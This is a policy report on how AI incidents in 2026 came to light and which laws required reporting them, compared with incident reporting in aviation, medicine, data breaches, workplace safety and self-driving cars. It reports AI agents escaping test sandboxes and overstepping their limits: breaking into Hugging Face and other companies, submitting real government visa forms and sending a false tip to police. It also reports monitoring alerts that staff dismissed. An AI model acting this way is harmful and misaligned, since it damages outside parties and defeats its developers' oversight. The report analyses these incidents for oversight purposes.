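The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. That limit is reasonable, since the state gains little from hearing about every stolen password, but agents that escape a sandbox and attack another company are much closer to the dangers SB 53 was written to address. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the case.

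Even if SB 53 had applied, the brief report it requires would not have answered many of Arnold and Llerena's questions, including whether similar events had happened before. OpenAI answered that question in August in a document that California law did not require.

### Was it reportable in the EU?

European officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public (Foo, 2026). OpenAI must therefore have told them by 21 July, a day after it linked its models to the attack. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

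Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act itself required the Hugging Face attack to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention computer intrusions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the attack arguably caused none of the harms listed in the definition. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but are not binding. A company that had not signed the code could therefore claim that it did not have to report a similar intrusion.

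Whether a model has been released may also affect whether its developer has to report an incident. The Act's duties apply to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model. If the next attack involves only an unreleased model, its developer will have a stronger case for not reporting it.

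OpenAI's three known dealings with the Commission over incidents followed no common pattern:

- **Hugging Face.** OpenAI informed the Commission's AI Office, which found the documents that the company had volunteered insufficient and asked for more.
- **A German wiki.** OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki in the spring. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a formal serious incident report, but did not say when it arrived or which article of the Act applied.
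- **"RubyGems".** OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident with this name, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the wiki case does not obviously meet the Act's definition either. OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, and Hennis suggests that reading the definition narrowly would have looked inconsistent. The code also makes reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

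Hennis notes that the code requires signatories to reassess their safety framework when near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but requires them to report only serious incidents. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July could therefore have prompted a review inside OpenAI without any regulator learning of them.

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack, and was adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026). In October, it announced that it was requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*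 (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases against the two companies and might open them in December or January.

### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the tests' instructions described a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

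Anthropic put only part of the blame on the faulty set-up. It also judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. If that is correct, none of them involved the deception that California's fourth category requires, however dangerous the break-ins might have been. UK government testers separately reported another case.

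The cases Anthropic disclosed in October involved public authorities. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer thinks the case closely matches the federal definition of a control incident.

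In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A false tip can send officers after an innocent person, and the police could not discount this one until they knew an AI model had written it.

### Meta, Google and an Australian portal

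Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public about this nearly two months after it happened, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

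In Google's case, an outside laboratory was running the test and would hold much of the evidence. Under the EU's and the states' rules on frontier models, the duty to report falls on the developer, so a developer in this position depends on its testing partner to notice a problem and tell the developer about it.

In another OpenAI case, one of the company's agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Neither the EU's rules nor California's would clearly have covered the breach, and neither requires companies to notify a foreign government.

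### How the cases came to light

The table counts eleven cases by who first made them public. It treats Google's three companies as one case because they came from one test run, and leaves out the Australian and "RubyGems" cases, where the first public source is less clear.

| First public source | Cases | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 7 | Anthropic's four break-ins, its visa applications and its police tip; Meta's case |
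| The press | 2 | The German wiki; Google's case |
| The victim | 1 | Hugging Face |
| A government tester | 1 | The UK testers' case |
| A report required by law | 0 | |

The table does not include outside researchers, although they may have helped uncover some of the cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists independent research among the ways the public learned of the year's incidents.

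Developers made most of the disclosures, but Anthropic alone accounts for six of the seven. It may have had more incidents than its competitors, searched its records more thoroughly or been more willing to publish, and the count doesn't show which. The table also omits cases that developers never noticed or chose not to reveal.

No incidents became public through legally required reports, partly because reports to the AI Office or to California are not routinely published. The Commission knew about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's first three cases before the public did. In the United States, however, Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident so far has clearly met the states' definition of what must be reported. Most of the attacks also exposed no personal data, so state data breach laws gave the companies no separate reason to report them.

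### Where the time went

Because reporting deadlines start at discovery, it matters where each case stalled.

| Case | Event and detection | Notice to those affected or to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July; Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the Commission by 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
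| German wiki | Spring; OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew for weeks before any public statement | The Commission, on an undisclosed date | Reuters, early September |
| Australian portal | OpenAI discovered it | The Australian government, a month after discovery | By late September |
| Anthropic's first three | Tests before 30 July | The Commission, before publication | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Visa applications | May and August | The US government, from Anthropic | Anthropic, October |
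| Police tip | Sent in July; Anthropic detected it in late September | The police, early October | Anthropic, October |
| Google's three companies | During an outside laboratory's test | No public notice for nearly two months | Google, September, after a press inquiry |

A 72-hour deadline would have made a large difference in Australia, where OpenAI knew about the breach for a month. It would have done little for the Philadelphia police, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. To notice it sooner, Anthropic would have had to check what its test agents were sending to real websites.

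The Hugging Face case involved a third kind of delay. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack, but staff investigated it and let the test continue. More monitoring would not have helped if staff still judged the alerts harmless. A rule could require companies to define in advance which warnings require them to stop a test.

### Incidents before release

At least nine of the eleven cases arose during testing, so reporting rules for finished products would not cover most of them. For example, the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems concerns systems already on the market, so it would not cover the visa applications, which came from a model under test.

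Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers should focus more on models that companies have not released. Developers are often the first to use their most capable models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. Outsiders cannot avoid a model they have never heard of, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. California's law covers internal models, but its requirement of injury or deception excludes most of what happened. The federal practices of October 2026 directly address training and evaluation, but they are voluntary.

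Companies test for dangerous abilities before release, and a duty to report every odd result could discourage difficult tests. A rule could avoid much of this problem by covering only tests whose effects reach an outside system. It would cover all nine testing cases but leave out near misses, such as a failed escape that stayed inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's early warnings would be among those lost.

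### What the disclosures changed

OpenAI made the clearest changes. It stopped work on the research model, isolated its tests more tightly, and expanded the automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also told JFrog, which supplies the affected software, about the flaws its agents had used. It then helped test the fixes, which should benefit JFrog's other customers.

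OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company already knew the details of the attack when it made this estimate. The estimate does not show how often the monitoring would miss a new kind of attack, or whether staff would act on the alert.

The effect on other developers is harder to establish. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed cases within about two months of OpenAI's announcement, which would be consistent with companies searching their own records. OpenAI's review found a few more accounts that its models had accessed during other evaluations. But the order of events does not prove that one company's disclosure caused another's, and in Google's case the immediate prompt was a newspaper's inquiry.

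Some government responses, including California's review of SB 53 and the White House demand for disclosure, have a documented link to the cases. The link is weaker for the federal practices on control incidents, because NIST held its workshop on AI incidents in May, before any of these cases became public. The disclosures may have made the federal guidance more urgent without being the reason for it.

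Nobody yet knows whether these changes have made incidents rarer. If developers watch their agents more closely in 2027, they will probably find more incidents even if the agents cause fewer. A useful comparison would need both the number of breaches and the number of test runs with access to real systems, but the developers' 2026 disclosures reported individual events rather than rates.

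## Has incident reporting made other industries safer?

Supporters of AI incident reporting often cite aviation and medicine, which have collected reports for decades. Reports in those fields have led to many specific fixes, but it is much harder to show that they have lowered the overall rate of accidents or injuries. The most rigorous studies of disclosure come from data breaches and workplace safety, because governments introduced disclosure there in ways that gave researchers a comparison group.

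### Aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain after a misunderstanding over a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but, according to NASA (2021), had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, lets pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report hazards and their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to confide in the agency that enforces the rules.

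The FAA also offers limited immunity. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA finds that a violation took place. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days. They group it with other reports of the same event and may phone the reporter for details. If they see a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. NASA then returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of submission and destroys the original report. Some reports go into a public database with the identifying details removed.

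By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA's briefing gives examples of the results. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The FAA agreed to correct a discrepancy between two charts about which direction waiting aircraft should circle. A third alert was about confusing instructions on the ground at Charlotte, but the airport already knew of the problem, so the alert may have added little.

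These examples are good evidence that reports lead to repairs, but they do not show that ASRS lowered the accident rate. The system opened to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of US airlines without it to compare against. Aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and any of these improvements could explain a fall in accidents.

The number of reports also doesn't show whether reporting improved safety. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase, but the danger of flying did not rise by that much. A better test would be whether hazards that prompted an alert caused fewer repeat incidents than similar hazards that prompted none.

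### Hospitals

Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation, and their systems spread after *To Err Is Human*, an influential report on medical error, came out in 1999. England's national system received 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012, of which about 1% concerned severe harm or death. By one estimate, filling in the forms took the entire working time of up to 1,184 health service employees.

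*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published between 1999 and 2014. Eight compared incident reports with other ways of finding harm. Four of those eight compared them with chart review, which means reading patients' medical records for signs that something went wrong.

Chart review usually found more harm than staff reports did. At one English hospital, the records showed patients unexpectedly moved to intensive care, taken back to the operating theatre or readmitted, but staff had reported none of these cases. At a Dutch hospital, chart review also found more harm overall, but surgeons reported some serious events that it missed.

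In an Australian intensive care unit, by contrast, staff reports identified more preventable incidents than chart review, explained them better and took far less effort to collect. They also covered near misses, which the medical records did not. But senior doctors had encouraged reporting during ward rounds, so a hospital that only provides a form should not expect the same result.

These comparisons suggest that hospitals should use reports to learn how things go wrong and another method to estimate how often.

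The other 35 studies in the review looked at what reporting had changed. In 33 of them, Stavropoulou and colleagues found practical corrections such as new labels, checklists or rules on prescribing. Far fewer studies measured whether patients were better off, and the results of those were mixed:

- A US hospital introduced bar codes for blood transfusions, and its researchers judged the new system three times safer than the manual one.
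- A Canadian hospital held training sessions on preventing transfusions of the wrong blood type, but the rate of errors did not change.
- A British children's hospital recorded 6 medication errors a year, down from 9.8, after a second person began checking medicines before they left the pharmacy.
- Trinity Health, a US hospital group, reported a 26% fall in death rates, adjusted for how ill its patients were, after it introduced a reporting system.

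The last two results are hard to interpret. Recorded errors can fall because staff make fewer mistakes or because they report fewer of them. Trinity Health was running several improvement programmes at once, and its researchers conceded that they could not credit the reporting system alone.

Stavropoulou and colleagues found little evidence of better outcomes for patients. This does not show that reporting fails, because many of the studies only described a hospital's own project and did not try to measure outcomes. The review also selected studies for relevance without grading their quality. None of the 35 studies examined whether reports had exposed management failures, such as too few staff on a ward.

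Later work has not settled whether incident reporting makes patients safer. *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems*, a guide written after nearly 20 years of experience, still describes the benefits of reporting as "a work in progress". Health Quality Ontario lists common reasons staff don't report incidents, including fear of blame, too little feedback and the belief that reporting won't make patients safer.

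### Medicines

A clinical trial of a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 50,000. Drug regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions after a medicine goes on sale. Unlike NASA, they can order changes themselves.

One study in Stavropoulou and colleagues' review examined the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 1969 to 2002. Over that period, 75 drug products left the market because of safety concerns, and another 11 came under special restrictions. Many more gained new warnings on their labels. In Australia, doctors learned from reports that the antibiotic flucloxacillin could damage the liver, and its use fell significantly. The FDA figures don't show how many withdrawals depended on the reports, since regulators can also draw on trials and other research.

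Many adverse reactions to drugs and vaccines are never reported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. Regulators can still find dangers in incomplete data through disproportionality analysis, which means looking for reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

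Suppose, to use invented figures, that a regulator holds 101,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug.

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 3% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of those about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio:

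*(30 / 1,000) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 3*

If the new drug were like the others, about 10 of its 1,000 reports would concern liver injury, and as many as 30 would very rarely occur by chance. The regulator would have to be more careful with smaller numbers, because if it expected one report, it would still get three or more by chance about 8% of the time.

The ratio can stay the same even when most reactions go unreported. If people report only one reaction in 20, every number in the table is a twentieth of the true figure, and the ratio is still 3. It also stays at 3 if doctors report all reactions to the new drug twice as often as reactions to older ones, because doubling every number in the top row doesn't change the 3%.

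The method fails when people start reporting one combination of drug and reaction more often. If news stories about the new drug and liver disease raised those reports from 10 to 30, the ratio would climb from about 1 to 3 although the drug was no more dangerous. The method can also miss a real danger. If the drug caused a rash that led to another 2,000 reports, liver injury would make up only 1% of the drug's reports, and the ratio would drop to 1.

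The ratio also doesn't measure the risk to a patient, since the 30 reports could come from 10,000 people taking the drug or from 10 million. The regulator's staff use a high ratio to decide which cases to read and what to study next.

### Data breach notices

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. The laws might reduce identity theft because people who receive a notice can close an account or block new loans in their name, and because companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices.

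*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tests the laws' effect by counting the identity theft complaints that victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Counting breaches would be a poor test, because the laws force companies to reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet.

The study isolated the effect of the laws by using their different starting dates. California's law came first, in 2003. Eight states followed in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and five still had no law at the end of 2009. For each half-year, the researchers compared the change in complaints in states that had adopted a law with the change in states that had not. For example, if complaints rose by 10% in the first group and 16% in the second, the estimated effect of the laws would be a reduction of about six percentage points. This comparison cancels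 out national trends and permanent differences between states.

In their published paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. In an earlier version, they estimated 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). When they used complaints per 100,000 people, the fall was about 4% and the statistical evidence was weaker. Stricter laws appeared to work no better than lenient ones.

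States might have passed the laws because identity theft was rising, but the researchers found no sign that the worst-affected states acted sooner. The laws could also have made people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting mentions of identity theft in local newspapers, and the result held.

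In a longer study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) also found less identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches either, though this is weaker evidence against the laws, since a law could make breaches rarer while causing more of them to be reported.

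Kesari (2023) argues in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that the effect of these laws depends on what they require. Kesari compared the states that adopted each provision with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before adoption. The table shows the estimated effects on reports of identity theft.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
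| Notify the people affected | Down 3–5% |
| Let victims sue | Down 3–5% |
| Notify a state regulator | Down about 10% |
| Cover encrypted data | Down about 10% |
| Disclose even breaches that the company considers low-risk | Up about 5% |

These results conflict with those of Vaaler and Greenwood, who found no effect on breaches from any type of law they examined. The results also share the weakness of all studies based on complaints, since people notified of a harmless breach may worry and complain more. This could explain some of the 5% increase.

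Customers also seem unlikely to punish companies for breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) examined a US retailer's sales at 302 stores over the 20 weeks around its disclosure of a large breach, and found no evidence that revenue fell. One retailer may not be typical, but Romanosky and colleagues cite other evidence that points the same way. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored letters telling them of a breach. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

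### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity had a much larger effect in a study of workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. It sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press but did not make the cutoff public.

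Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of poor safety. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA would issue a press release about only the first. If safety improves more around the first workplace than around the second, publicity is the likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

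Johnson looked at workplaces within five kilometres of one publicised in a press release, all in the same industry. After the press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at these neighbours, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. By comparison, a normal OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%. The neighbours also had fewer of the serious accidents that trigger an inspection.

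Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier working paper on the same policy (Johnson 2017) gave a cautious estimate of at least 40. The finding that publicity works is therefore firmer than any exact estimate of how many inspections a press release can replace.

OSHA can find violations only at the workplaces it inspects, a difficulty Johnson discusses in an appendix. If a press release changed which workplaces were inspected, perhaps by prompting more workers to complain, the comparison could be misleading. The fall in serious accidents makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

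The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions, which suggests that employers were worried about how their workers would respond to bad publicity, rather than about OSHA becoming stricter. Publicity may achieve little where nobody can punish a company for a poor record.

OSHA's press releases publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, so a company could not avoid the embarrassment by staying silent. Publicising companies' own incident reports in the same way might give them a reason to report less.

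### What did the more successful systems have in common?

Current and former aviation professionals read the reports sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and they have the expertise to tell whether a mistake came from a confusing chart or a careless pilot. In hospitals, Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reporting worked better when the clinical team ran it than when a central department did. They also found that reporting was more likely to improve safety where the definition of an incident was clear, as it was for blood transfusions.

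People who report incidents also need to hear back. NASA sends them proof of submission and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports. In one of the hospital studies, by contrast, most staff believed that nobody investigated their reports, which gave them little reason to file another.

Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it sends alerts to the FAA and to airports, which can. Drug regulators can withdraw a product. Kesari's estimates fit this pattern, since notifying a regulator was associated with a larger fall in identity theft than notifying only the people affected.

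Nobody has tested these conditions by setting up similar systems with and without them, so they are patterns rather than proven causes. Well-run organisations may be more likely to respond to their staff and also to have fewer accidents.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known official comparison between AI and other industries in a report that Governor Newsom requested in September 2024 and received in June 2025. They cite the reporting systems for aircraft, road vehicles, vaccines and cyberattacks as models for AI. They think "adverse event reporting" could reveal unforeseen harms, prompt companies to fix faults before they cause an accident, and improve coordination between government and industry. It could also cost less than other regulation, because companies have to report only when something goes wrong.

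Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily. They would start with a narrow list of harms, so that serious reports aren't lost among trivial ones, and revise the list as the government learns more. SB 53 similarly requires developers to report, lets the public report and defines reportable incidents narrowly. The Hugging Face attack fell outside that definition. California's November 2026 proposals to expand reporting are the kind of revision that Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

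The report also describes difficulties, including under-reporting and the cost of reading the incident reports received. It mentions an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports would cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. It claims that the benefits probably far exceed this cost, but bases the claim on widely varying estimates of the damage cyberattacks do rather than on a measured reduction in attacks.

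The comparison is weaker for AI in several respects. One is that a medicine stays the same for years, while a chatbot may change every month. Suppose a company releases 12 versions in a year and receives 1,000 reports about each. Normally 1% of the reports concern dangerous medical advice, but for one faulty version 3% do. The share for the whole year rises only to about 1.2%, which would be easy to overlook. An analyst who knew which version each report was about would see the fault at once, but many reporting forms have no field for it.

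Exposure is also harder to measure for AI. Airlines count flights, and regulators can estimate from prescriptions how many people take a medicine, but outsiders have no such figures for most AI systems.

The causes of AI incidents are also less clear than those of incidents involving medicines. Every tablet in a batch should contain the same substance, but a chatbot's answer depends on the user's question, the deployer's instructions and any connected tools or documents. Two reports of the same bad advice may therefore have different causes, and one of the users may have been trying to provoke it.

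Bommasani and colleagues add that reporting works best when the people who report and the regulator want the same thing. A pilot who reports a misleading chart has a reason to want it corrected, since they may have to use it again. An AI developer that reports a dangerous fault may mainly face an investigation and bad publicity, especially if the fault harmed someone who isn't a customer.

In other respects AI should be easier to monitor and fix. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o for all its users, much less time than a manufacturer would need to replace a part in every aircraft. A developer that keeps logs can also reread the conversations in which something went wrong, and sample others to estimate how much harm went unreported. Hospitals did this with patients' records, and several discovered how much their reporting systems missed. Outsiders could run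 the same check on an AI system only if the developer gave them access to its logs or the law required it to.

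## What has mandatory reporting shown for self-driving cars and AI medical devices?

Since 2021, a US regulator has required car companies to report crashes involving automated driving. US rules on reporting faulty medical devices, which date from 1995, also apply to devices that use AI. The crash reports have helped regulators find specific faults. The medical reports have been less useful, because they often lack basic facts and because many of AI's typical errors don't show up in any single patient's case.

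### The crash reporting order

Crash reporting began with *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

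A company must report a crash if it happened on a public road, the system was in use at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and the consequences were serious enough. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was at fault.

| | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a pedestrian or cyclist hit, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
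| Report by the 15th of the next month | Lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage, or with less damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Nothing |
| Reports NHTSA expects each year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. A customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it. Only companies that NHTSA has named must report. If a crash involves several of them, such as a carmaker and a software supplier, one report is usually enough, but each company must make sure somebody files it. The fine for breaking the rules is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

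In 2023, NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order to introduce a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins (2023) in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The 2025 amendment removed the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of many minor ones. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, estimates that each report takes a company about two hours and that the changes cut the total work from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

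In the same notice, NHTSA kept the order unchanged after reviewing public comments. The order named 106 companies at the time and runs for three years, until April 2028. NHTSA is planning a regulation to make the order's requirements permanent.

### Why crashes per company mislead

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, which it aims to update monthly. Anyone can count the crashes for each company, but companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. The following figures are invented.

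| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 200 | 50 |
| Miles driven | 100 million | 5 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 10 |

Company A has four times as many crashes as Company B but a fifth of its crash rate. Even the rates could mislead if A drives mostly on quiet suburban roads and B in a crowded city centre.

Companies can report only the crashes they know about, and adding miles would not solve this problem. Suppose two carmakers' assistance systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One maker's cars transmit crash data automatically, so it learns of 90. The other relies on owners to get in touch and learns of 30. The first maker's system would appear three times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's web page on the data, warns against comparing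 companies for this reason, and also warns that companies have sometimes recorded driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa.

Automatically collected data may also undercount some of the worst crashes. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a 2026 letter to NHTSA that a severe crash may destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla.

Several commenters on the order wanted more data, such as total miles driven. NHTSA replied that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for a warning system, but it means the reports cannot show whether automated driving is becoming safer. Even simple trends are hard to interpret after the 2025 amendment, because a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could come from the new damage threshold.

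### From reports to investigations and recalls

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system, failed to detect when poor visibility had impaired it, and so failed to warn the driver. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) attributes the investigation to crash reports made under the order, which is clear evidence that the reports can direct a regulator's attention to a particular fault. NHTSA closed the preliminary investigation in March 2026, but that alone doesn't show whether the reports led to a repair, because the agency closes preliminary investigations both when it drops a case and when it moves to a fuller investigation.

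In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The order requires comma.ai to report crashes, but NHTSA also learns of them from police reports, complaints and the press, so it is unclear whether a mandatory report prompted this investigation.

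A warning system also depends on prompt reports. In 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed.

Some dangerous behaviour never triggers a report because the car hits nothing. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. NHTSA investigated, and in December 2025 Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update. The company reported no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A working fix should have left very few incidents,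 though more driving or closer attention could explain some of the later ones.

Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for how cars behaved at intersections where a person was directing traffic. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that the recalls came days after California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said three of the cars had driven into construction zones on separate occasions. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

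In July 2026, the head of NHTSA also described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by blocking the road may cause a death without anyone recording a crash.

NHTSA can investigate such cases, but it has to learn about them in some other way. In May 2026 it declined to require reports of near misses because it said this would increase the work for companies.

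### Cruise, October 2023

The order's best-known enforcement case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes what Cruise told NHTSA. In a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees left the dragging out of their summary. They tried to play a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report, filed that afternoon, also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required details of what happened after the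 crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but another report ten days after the crash still omitted the dragging. Its 30-day report did mention the dragging, according to Smith (2024), a legal scholar.

California revoked Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver, and a month after the crash the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024). In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance.

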